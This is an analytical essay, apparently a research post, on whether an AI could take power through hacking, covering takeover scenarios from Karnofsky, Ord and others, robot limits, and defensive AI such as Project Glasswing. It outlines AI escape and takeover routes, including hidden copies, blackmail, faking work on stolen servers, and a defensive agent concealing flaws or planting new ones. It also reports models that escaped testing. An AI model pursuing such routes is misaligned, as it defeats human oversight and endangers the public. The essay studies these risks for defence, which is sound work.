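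In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's “Subversion Trilemma”* (2022), Jason Healey objected that this assessment leaves out several important factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022). He accepted that hacking is useful in many settings but argued that it tends to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. Few goals are more important than taking control of a society, and the goal would also be urgent for an AI whose developer was about to replace it.

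In *A new and better quiet option*, Maschmeyer (2023) divided subversion into manipulation, erosion and overthrow, and concluded that cyber operations can achieve only erosion, the gradual weakening of an opponent. If he is right, past conflicts provide almost no evidence that a digital route to power can end in overthrow.

According to a Lawfare review of his book, Maschmeyer thinks hacking is often less effective than older methods of subversion. One reason is that a spy whose trick fails can blackmail a guard or force a door, but a hacker can't threaten a program into accepting a wrong password. An AI could threaten the person who knows the password, but it would then be relying on coercion again.

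### What faster labour would change

Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control holds when all else is equal, including the attacker's skill. An attacker who becomes much more skilled might gain all three together, which Maschmeyer says would count against his theory. He also allows for rare successes by hackers with exceptional skill and luck. AI could make exceptional skill common, and the results on AISI's hardest simulated network suggest that this has begun.

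An AI that makes many attempts would also need less luck, provided the targets are interchangeable. If an operation has a 5 percent chance of success against any one company, an AI that tries it on 100 companies should expect about five successes. This is very useful to an attacker who needs money or computers, but much less so to one who needs a particular army's command system.

Speed would improve most, but only for the part of an operation that consists of work. The total time is

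time = hours of work ÷ speed of the worker + hours of waiting

Suppose the 19 months of the first Ukrainian grid attack had consisted of 12 months of work and 7 months of waiting, perhaps for an employee to open an email or log in to the right machine. An AI that worked 100 times as fast would still need a little over 7 months, because it could not shorten the waiting. If only one of the 19 months had been spent waiting, the AI would need a little over five weeks.

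The number of targets could grow much more, because a human team studies a few systems at a time, while a thousand copies of an AI could study a thousand. The need for secrecy would still limit that number. If each victim has a 2 percent chance of noticing the intruder before the attack begins, an AI preparing to attack 20 victims has a 67 percent chance that none will notice. With 200 victims, that chance falls to about 2 percent. Working faster would help, because defenders would have less time to notice. If the chance of discovery fell to 0.1 percent per victim, the AI would have an 82 percent chance of preparing all 200 attacks unnoticed.

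Attacking many targets at once would also slow recovery. If a country had 100 expert repair teams and each needed a week to restore one organisation, restoring 5,000 organisations would take them 50 weeks. In practice, many victims would repair their own systems, and the teams would start with hospitals and power stations. Still, the quick recoveries in Ukraine followed attacks on one sector at a time, so they are a poor guide to recovery from an attack on thousands of organisations in a single night.

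Faster labour would do less to improve control over the effects. In 1988 the Morris worm, which Maschmeyer describes as a harmless tool for mapping the internet, spread so aggressively that it caused massive disruption. Its author misjudged what it would do, despite having the code. Modern targets involve people and machinery as well as code. Chin describes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when one large sell order and the reactions of automated traders wiped almost $1 trillion off American share prices. Prices rebounded within half an hour, and nobody had planned either the fall or the recovery.

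An AI could run better simulations than past attackers did. But it would often lack the facts those simulations need, such as whether a substation has a manual switch or how its night staff behave in an emergency. It could learn some of these facts from stolen documents, but others become known only during an attack, when people start to improvise.

Past attackers may have held back because they feared retaliation. If so, their record understates what an AI could do by hacking, since it would have no cities to bomb. Gartzke suggests another reason, that most of them saw little to gain. If he is right, an AI would gain just as little from the same attacks. Simulations lend his view some support. War on the Rocks reports that players, including national security experts, rarely escalate in response to hacking alone, which suggests that attackers have less to fear than one might think. But those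 players were reluctant to risk a world war with another state, and people who discovered an AI attacking their power grid might be much quicker to shut down the data centres running it.

Scholars also know more about failures than about successes, since the best-hidden operations may never be discovered. Some governments may have access to foreign power grids that they are saving for a war. And since no government is known to have tried to conquer a country by hacking alone, the lack of successful examples is weak evidence that such an attempt would fail. E-International Relations cites a 2015 study by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness which found that cyber conflict between rival states was rare and mostly mild. Because the attacks were mostly mild, they are not good evidence of what severe attacks would achieve.

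An AI running in ordinary data centres would also face a limit that human attackers did not, because it would need the grid it was threatening. A government can black out an enemy's cities without losing its own power. Backup generators can keep a data centre running for a while, but they depend on people to deliver fuel.

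## Whether seizing power can do without physical skill

Data centres need people to replace broken parts and guard the doors. An AI that took power would still need that work done, but it might not have to do the work itself. Some writers on AI risk therefore think that physical skill matters less than it seems.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky makes the case at length in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes only AIs that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer, whereas Bostrom imagined an AI far cleverer than any human. Karnofsky also assumes that these AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, because he is asking only whether they would succeed.

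He begins with how many of them there could be. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computation that went into training could then run a single copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, reserves included, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their number might soon reach billions. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a planet of skilled humans, nearly as populous as ours and growing fast, who were trying to bring down our civilisation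 over the internet. He thinks we should be worried about them even though they could never set foot here.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies run these copies for profit, so the copies don't have to steal chips or hide on rented ones. The AIs mostly behave well, and people give them more and more to do, perhaps including operating vehicles, robots and military drones. Karnofsky expects people to catch a few AIs misbehaving but to keep using AI anyway.

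Numbers wouldn't protect the AIs if people could attack or switch off the few places that held most of the servers. They would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. He suggests several ways to get one:

- People whom the AIs had deceived, threatened or won over with promises could rent land and servers in their own names.
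- AIs that found security flaws in a company's servers could fake the signs of doing the company's work while they used the machines for their own.
- AIs that already operated drones and other weapons could defend a site themselves, or make a deal with a government to protect it.

The authorities might find a headquarters hard to recognise, since on paper it would belong to humans. It could use its earnings to buy more land and build more factories. Eventually it might have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. AIs elsewhere would then join in. People could shut down the ones they caught, but would lose the use of their own servers and robots in doing so, while the headquarters kept all its machines.

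If Karnofsky is right, an AI could start on this path without a body. The later steps still require physical work, because somebody has to build the factories and the weapons. In his scenario, the AIs rely on human allies and robots for that. They also need nearly all other AIs to cooperate, including the ones people would use to look for such a plot, because a few informers could ruin it.

The argument supports the objection from code less than it first appears to. Karnofsky's AIs can manage companies, do research, trade shares and recruit people. A model that was superb at hacking but mediocre at everything else could do little of what he describes. He also considers a world with few AIs, where one hacks into some servers, makes a few copies of itself, recruits a few allies and earns the money to rent more machines. This scenario is much closer to the objection, but the AI would face the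 same shortage of suitable chips and daily risk of discovery as any escaped copy.

### Power through words

The philosopher Toby Ord calls it a misconception, driven by Hollywood and the media, that an AI would need robots to take control. In an extract from his book *The Precipice* (2020) that Nautilus published, he points out that an AI without robots can still produce words, pictures and sounds. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by using words to convince millions of other people to fight for them, rather than through their own physical strength.

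In Ord's scenario, an AI begins by hiding thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, taking over millions more machines, and emptying the bank accounts it finds there. Then it uses the money, blackmail or propaganda to get people to work for it. By this point, he thinks, it would be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. Human criminals have already done each of these things. But no criminal underworld has taken over the world, so much depends on the AI's next steps, which Ord suggests could include manipulating the leaders of major powers, inventing new weapons and improving its own intelligence.

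His examples are good evidence that a ruler's own physical strength hardly matters, but weaker evidence that words are enough. He picked three men who succeeded, and far more people have made speeches without gaining power. The three also had armies or police to deal with anyone who was not convinced. Their followers knew whom they were following, whereas an AI would have to persuade people to serve a machine or pass as human for years.

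An AI could also work through a human leader. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that an AI could choose a human proxy, or more realistically several, and help them take over a country. To the objection that even dictators had to work within limits set by other people, the essay replies that they still had enough power to build the weapons and infrastructure they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. That seems true of Stalin, but a dictator's power helps the AI only if the dictator remains obedient, and one who commands the police can order them to shut down the AI's data centre.

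### Three versions of the digital route

If the pump that cools a data centre breaks down, an AI that controls every computer in the building can switch to a spare pump, but it can't repair the broken one. The AI's next step depends on which version of the digital route we assume.

In one version of the scenario, an AI seizes power through control of computers instead of physical competence. It never arranges repairs itself, but relies on equipment that computers already operate and on staff who make repairs because that is their job and nothing seems wrong. This works only if automation or routine already covers everything the AI needs, and if control of computers is enough to make people obey or leave them unable to resist. Disruption from past hacking has rarely led to lasting control, which is strong evidence against this version.

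In another version, the AI relies on people for physical skill. It writes to a repair firm from the manager's e-mail account and pays the bill, or it threatens or deceives someone into doing the job. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects powerful AI to have no body but to be able to direct people, order materials and supervise experiments through a computer. An AI that relies on people in this way has to find enough of them with the right skills in the right places and keep them working for it, with very few of them reporting it.

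The third possibility is that the AI uses its digital skill to keep itself running until robots can repair the pump, and then takes control of the robots. For this to work, capable robots have to become common, the AI has to be able to command them, and it has to last until then with its aims unchanged and undiscovered.

An AI might well combine these, for example by hiring people until it had robots, but they are worth separating because different evidence applies to each.

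### The people who keep AI running

The strongest reason to doubt that an AI could do without people is the amount of work it takes to keep computers running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, described this work in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AIs that, with all the chips, power plants and robots supporting it, could keep making copies of itself if all humans suddenly died.

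Just to keep running, such a population of AIs would have to repair and eventually replace its power supply, its chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. It would also have to find substitutes for whatever ran out. Cotra says that AIs clearly can't do all this today. An AI that killed or drove away the people who do this work would soon fail.

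In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. Lee agrees, and the two disagree mainly about how fast the number will fall. Lee thinks a robot may do 99 percent of many jobs and still need a person nearby for the rest. The people also have to be in the right places. If a chip factory needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables.

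Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on workers who know the right settings for a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on this knowledge, since chip production is a bottleneck. She also argues that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

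She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Lee and Cotra came closer to agreement on an intermediate stage, in which AIs make the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out the physical tasks. Lee expects this to become possible a decade or more before robots can fully replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks it would still take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra considers whether a few thousand might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots. The number matters for a takeover because an AI might find a few thousand workers by threatening some people and attracting willing defectors, but it could hardly recruit tens of millions in secret.

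### Extinction and control

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at what an AI could do with nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change.

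The team concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would also leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the researchers thought that a combination of diseases could probably be close to 100 percent lethal if the AI could also reach communities that isolated themselves. Another possible method they found was manufacturing a few hundred megatons of industrial gases that warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide does.

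According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail without any one of them:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
2. It would have to control the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and conceal what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to carry on without people to support it, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

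Hacking skill is most directly relevant to the second of these and might help with concealment. The fourth is the same as Cotra's self-sufficiency, which requires physical competence.

In *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI could rule people without killing them all. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's population of 9 million. On this view, an AI needs only to convince people that resistance is hopeless. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction. The group also notes that RAND's disease scenario relied on widespread, capable robots, whereas an AI might hire people to spread the disease.

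The reply is right that conquerors seldom kill everyone. But Rotterdam is an awkward example for a digital route, because the German army had already been fighting on Dutch soil for four days. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy with aircraft and soldiers. An AI that controlled only computers would need another way to make resistance look hopeless.

Cotra also thinks that AIs might take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always relied on other people's labour, though this gives the ruled some leverage. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920, a general strike helped bring down their government within days. An AI would be more vulnerable to a strike than those troops were, because it would stop working without electricity. But it might be better at spotting the organisers, and many people would keep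 the power on for their own homes and hospitals.

### How far robots lag behind

If robots were about to match human workers, an AI's dependence on people would soon end. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives one indication of the gap between robots and human workers by comparing time horizons in several fields. Its figures come from existing tests and describe the best models of about March 2025.

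| Field | 50 percent time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | – | Doubling about every 20 months |

Driving is the only physical skill in this table, and it improved by far the most slowly. At its rate of 0.6 doublings a year, a horizon takes ten years to grow 64-fold. At the four-month doubling time that was typical for software, the same growth takes two years.

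METR calls these estimates noisy. For Tesla, it counted an hour of driving without human intervention as success at an hour-long task. The data came from a website that collects reports from drivers, who may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla. METR's main findings also leave out robots that handle objects, which matter more for repairing pumps. In a later overview, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

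Researchers mostly report how often robots that handle objects complete a task. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) compares several systems on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, including these six.

| Task | ABot-M0 | GR00T N1.6 | V-JEPA Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a drawer and close it | 74% | 13% | 86% |
| Put a bottle in a cabinet and close it | 86% | 52% | 64% |
| Put milk in a microwave and close it | 46% | 14% | 68% |
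| Put a potato in a microwave and close it | 50% | 42% | 38% |
| Move a new object from a cutting board to a pan | 76% | 69% | 70% |
| Move a new object from a placemat to a bowl | 66% | 58% | 44% |

A person could do any of these tasks in a few seconds and would hardly ever fail. The robots' success also varies in ways that seem odd. V-JEPA Policy put milk in the microwave 68 percent of the time but a potato only 38 percent. A robot that succeeded at each step 86 percent of the time, the best score in the table, would complete ten steps in a row without retries only about 22 percent of the time.

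Longer tasks are harder in practice too. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of 120 simulated tasks, reports low overall success for general-purpose robot models. The models did worse as tasks got longer, and most also did worse with more objects in the scene. *RoboCasa365* (2026) tested models trained on 300 simulated household tasks. They did best on short, single tasks, worse on longer tasks included in their training, and worst on longer tasks that were new to them, though they sometimes succeeded at the new ones.

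Simulation leaves out worn parts, slippery surfaces and bad lighting, so real robots are a better test. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports on seven models controlling real robots. One of them, a fairly simple method called ACT, succeeded in 18 percent of attempts at ten tasks under familiar conditions and in 8 percent of attempts at eight tasks under changed ones. It folded a towel in two of five attempts under familiar conditions and never under changed ones. Newer methods may do considerably better, but ACT's results suggest how much a small change in the surroundings can matter.

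All of these are household tasks. Factory robots are much more reliable at the single motion they repeat all day, because engineers arrange everything around them. Lee points out that this is also why few factories want a humanoid robot. A simpler machine bolted to the floor does most of the job more cheaply, and a person brings it the parts. Such a factory would still stop without people, even though it is highly automated.

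AI's digital skill is therefore far ahead of its physical skill. The two Astra models worked for hours without help to take over AISI's hardened network, while robots still often failed to put a potato in a microwave.

### Why robots learn slowly

One reason for the lag is a shortage of data. People have written billions of lines of code, but nobody has kept a comparable record of how hands move, so the organisers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics competition, have to create their own data. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), the 2026 competition supplies 200 demonstrations of each of 100 household activities, about 1,950 hours in total. People recorded them by steering a simulated robot by remote control. One person working 40 hours a week could produce that much in about a year, whereas reading the code used to train a single language model would take many lifetimes.

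Trials on real robots are also slow. *VLA-REPLICA* ran more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each. These took over 20 hours, which left time to test each variant of each task only once per model. Simulated robots can practise in parallel, as coding models do, but simulators reproduce touch and friction imperfectly. Lee notes that lifting something without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. He and Cotra also discussed the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to collect the information human fingers use.

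Failures are also more serious, because a falling robot can hurt someone or damage itself. Lee thinks repairs alone could keep humanoid robots uneconomic for years, since a robot isn't much use if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

Physical skill is still improving. The BEHAVIOR Challenge doubled its number of tasks between 2025 and 2026. Developers of general-purpose AI are also working on robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a model for general-purpose robotics that Google announced in November 2026. METR found no field in which progress had stalled. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their bodies do, in which case better AI could make existing robots useful fairly quickly.

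Even so, physical skill may be falling further behind software skill, since it doubles several times more slowly if driving is representative. Robots would also have to be manufactured, however good their software. Cotra puts current production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, it would take about 13 years to make 100 million. Lee estimates that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. AI could shorten this by designing better factories, though somebody would still have to build them.

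### Which version is best supported

These delays are a serious problem for an AI that plans to wait for robots. A hidden copy with a 0.1 percent chance of discovery each day would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 13 years. An AI in ordinary commercial use would have to hide only its aims, but its developer would probably replace it many times in those years, and its plan would survive only if its successors shared it.

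If capable robots become common, hacking could become much more valuable. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that an attacker might find a flaw shared by many robots and take them all over. They imagine drones and driverless vehicles carrying explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block emergency services. They recommend that manufacturers favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones, and that governments set minimum security standards.

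Millions of robots are already in use, if one counts cars, drones and household machines. Most of them can move around but can't repair anything. An AI could do damage by hijacking them long before it could use them to maintain a power station. An AI that has to wait for better robots gains takeover competence late, as the original argument about order predicts. Digital skill would help it gain that competence but would not let it seize power any sooner.

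In the best supported version of the digital route, an AI gets people to do the physical work. Rulers and employers do this every day, and it requires no new machines. Much of it is already possible on a small scale, because people routinely take jobs from clients they have never met. An AI could also hack to steal money and secrets and obtain false identities, all of which would make this easier.

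Ruling a country is still much harder than hiring a repair firm. An AI that wanted lasting power would have to hold together a large organisation of people who could betray it, and training on code does not obviously teach that. It also could not easily use hacking to frighten a whole society into obedience. Tens of millions of people keep its chips and power stations working, mostly without thinking about AI, and an attack severe enough to make them obey might also stop them from getting to work.

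## How much the same skills help defenders

An AI's ability to take over depends on both its skill and how well people resist it. The training that makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at writing, testing and repairing software, so software owners can use such models to defend their systems. AI could therefore become much better at hacking without becoming more likely to succeed at a takeover.

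Suppose a company's software has 20 flaws, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each one in a given week. The attacker has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. If a better model doubles the chance for each flaw to 10 percent, the overall chance rises to 88 percent. But if the company first uses the same model to remove half the flaws, the attacker's chance falls to 65 percent.

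### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. For example, a leap-year fault in a calendar library might let contractors into an office building after their passes should have expired. A researcher who finds the fault reports it to the library's maintainers and commonly gives them a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing the details, according to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. The maintainers write a repair, test it and release it with a public notice. The doors will still open for expired passes until the lock company puts the repaired library into its product and somebody installs the new version in the building.

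An attacker can use the flaw for

opportunity = day the owner installs the repair − day the attacker finds the flaw

If the result is negative, the attacker is too late. The table gives some invented examples, with time measured from the day the software goes on sale.

| Situation | Attacker finds flaw | Defender finds flaw | Repair takes | Installation takes | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
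| Nobody has AI | Day 400 | Day 360 | 60 days | 30 days | 50 days |
| AI speeds up discovery for both | Day 40 | Day 36 | 60 days | 30 days | 86 days |
| AI also speeds up repair | Day 40 | Day 36 | 6 days | 30 days | 32 days |
| The same, on slow equipment | Day 40 | Day 36 | 6 days | 300 days | 302 days |
| Only the defender has AI, on slow equipment | Day 400 | Day 36 | 6 days | 300 days | None |

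When both sides find flaws ten times faster, the attacker gains, because the defender's lead shrinks from 40 days to 4 while repair and installation still take 90. Faster repair more than makes up for this in an ordinary office, but it makes little difference in a factory that installs updates only during its annual shutdown.

The last row is too optimistic, because once a repair is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. In that row the repair comes out on day 42. If an attacker needs 20 days to turn it into an exploit, the factory is exposed for 280 days, even though the attacker would not have found the flaw until day 400 without the repair.

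Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a 2025 assessment that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Organizations often take much longer to install repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* quotes Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, who says that most businesses check their systems for known flaws once a month, or once a week at best, and some only once a quarter. American officials were reportedly considering cutting the deadline for federal agencies to install repairs from an average of three weeks to three days.

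Old equipment is harder to defend. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that energy companies still run many systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet, and that older industrial equipment can be hard to update. A manufacturer that has stopped supporting a machine won't fix its flaws, so attackers can exploit them until the owner replaces or disconnects the machine.

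Repairing software also doesn't prevent every kind of intrusion. According to ITPro, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of these, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, don't require a software flaw, because the intruder tricks an employee or logs in with a real password.

### Project Glasswing

Defenders would do better if they had a strong model before attackers did. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to arrange this through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. IBM joined in May.

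Mosk compared these 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. He counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public in the six months before the launch and the six months after. Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent, or about 36 more a month for a firm that had averaged 29. The increase was largest for flaws that could do a lot of damage, so the firms were not just publishing trivial ones.

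The comparison's main weakness is that Anthropic chose the firms, picking some of the world's largest software makers, which might have found many more flaws in 2026 even without its help. The Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Mosk found no significant divergence between the two groups in the months before access, and no effect when he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. These checks make it unlikely that a long-standing trend explains the result, but they can't rule out some other change that affected large American firms in the same spring.

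When Mosk used 26 large firms outside China for comparison instead, the increase shrank to about 40 percent, with weaker statistical evidence. That comparison had to stop in May because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June, possibly including some of the 26. The short period may explain much of the difference. Even against the Chinese firms, the increase from two months before access was only about 27 percent in the first month of access and 68 percent in the second.

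The most direct evidence that Mythos Preview helped comes from the firms' own security teams, whose published finds rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. But reports from outsiders, who had no access to the model, also roughly tripled, and the firms' own finds account for only about a third of the total rise. Something else evidently also increased the number of reports, perhaps better public AI models or greater attention.

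Early access also shifted some human effort toward other companies' code. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Mythos Preview may therefore have indirectly given some protection to firms without access to it.

The firms repaired reported flaws about as quickly as they had before they had access. Back then, they repaired within 90 days only 28 percent of the flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes on researchers' findings. There may also be a large backlog of undisclosed flaws. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, those firms alone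 would need nearly two years to disclose 10,000 flaws.

Mosk found no measurable change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited, though he could rule out only a large change, such as a doubling. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, mainly because the firms disclosed many flaws that no attacker was using. Removing those flaws will still be useful if a later AI would have found them. But Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the repairs, which is the slowest stage of the race, so his study shows faster progress only in the early stages.

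### How long the head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have a comparable model. Open-weight models are especially important because their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests.

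GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier on AISI's short hacking tasks and a model released almost seven months earlier on its simulated networks. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later that month, AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest leading models. The Decoder reports that it still did better than GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

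In August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay is shorter than the average time American federal agencies have to install a patch.

By November, the gap between restricted and open-weight models looked small in some tests. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models attack two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reported the results for a restricted OpenAI model and an open-weight DeepSeek model.

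| | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved overall | About 81% | 73% |
| Goals achieved in the harder network | 27 of 31 | 21 of 31 |
| Cost of one attempt | $17–46 | $2–3 |

An attacker could make about 6 to 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model. Retries could easily make up for the lower score, unless an early failure alerted a defender. Two simulated networks are too few to show that the models are nearly equal in general, and DeepSeek fell further behind when it had to get from one company's network into another's.

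In another November test, the Israeli security firm A Security planted flaws in newly built web applications, so that no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five American models tested. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the American models. These figures leave out part of the cost of a full search, and the test included no models from Anthropic. Defenders can buy the same cheap searches as attackers. They may also prefer open models in an emergency, as Hugging Face did when the guardrails on closed models hindered its response to an attack, according to Fortune (2026).

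After the two Astra models solved Zero Energy, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre predicted that open models would probably have comparable hacking skill "during 2027". Help Net Security reports that he based this on AISI's estimates of how far open models lag behind the leading ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open equivalent between January and April 2027. That may be too soon, since Kimi K3 had not caught up with the latest leading models when the two institutes tested it.

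Haigh advised organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days and to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online. They should replace or take offline any internet-facing system they can't scan, repair or monitor, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside. They should also keep tested backups and practise recovering from an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh considered this advice more urgent than before, but not new. The advice is sound, but a company that checks for known flaws once a month can't repair them within hours.

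### Strong defenders and slow victims

Defenders have several advantages that a better model does not remove. They usually have more money than attackers and can read source code that attackers may have to steal. They can also test their own systems openly for months, whereas an intruder risks setting off an alarm. A repair to widely used software can protect millions of people.

AI might eventually help defenders remove whole classes of flaws. About 36 percent of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws involved mistakes in how a program uses memory, and some programming languages prevent most such mistakes automatically. Rewriting old software in those languages takes an enormous amount of work, but AI is getting better at it. techUK, in its summary of the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review, argues for this kind of prevention because people can't find and fix flaws by hand as fast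 as machines discover them. The rewriting will take years, and companies will keep adding new code with new flaws in the meantime.

An attacker needs only one way in, and often doesn't care whose network it is. The UK government warned business leaders in a letter that "attackers go where defences are weakest". Suppose 950 of 1,000 companies install a security fix within a day and the other 50 take three months. The average company is well protected, but an attacker still has 50 easy targets. The NCSC expects AI to widen the gap between companies like these, since well-resourced organisations will gain most from it.

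How much this helps an AI seeking power depends on what it needs. For money or access to ordinary computers, the 50 slow companies may be enough. Copying itself would be harder for a leading model, because few organisations hold its parameters or enough advanced chips to run it. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, which all had early access to Mythos Preview, so better defence could make escape harder still.

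Power stations, waterworks and factories have more equipment that is slow to update, so they may remain easy to disrupt. But disrupting them has rarely given hackers lasting control. Defensive AI will probably do more to stop an AI from taking power through computers than to stop it from doing damage.

### When the defender is an AI

All of this assumes that the AI doing the defensive work is on the defenders' side. According to Conventus Law, the British government plans a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would search for flaws at machine speed and later move towards repairing them automatically. Companies that want to repair flaws within hours will be tempted to do something similar, because human review takes time.

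A misaligned AI employed to find and repair software flaws would already have the source code, a list of unrepaired flaws and permission to change the software, so it would not need to break in. It could report all but ten of 10,000 flaws, and its employer would probably think it was doing excellent work. It could also write a repair that fixed one flaw and introduced another. A slow, thorough human reviewer might notice, but the employer bought the AI to avoid slow review.

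Nobody has shown that an AI has done this in real defensive work, but models have exceeded their instructions in other settings. After models escaped testing conditions and hacked several organisations, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026). In A Security's test, DeepSeek reported findings outside its assigned task on at least 4.5 percent of the leads it was given. This is not evidence of hidden aims, but a defensive agent that exceeds its task can damage systems it had no permission to touch.

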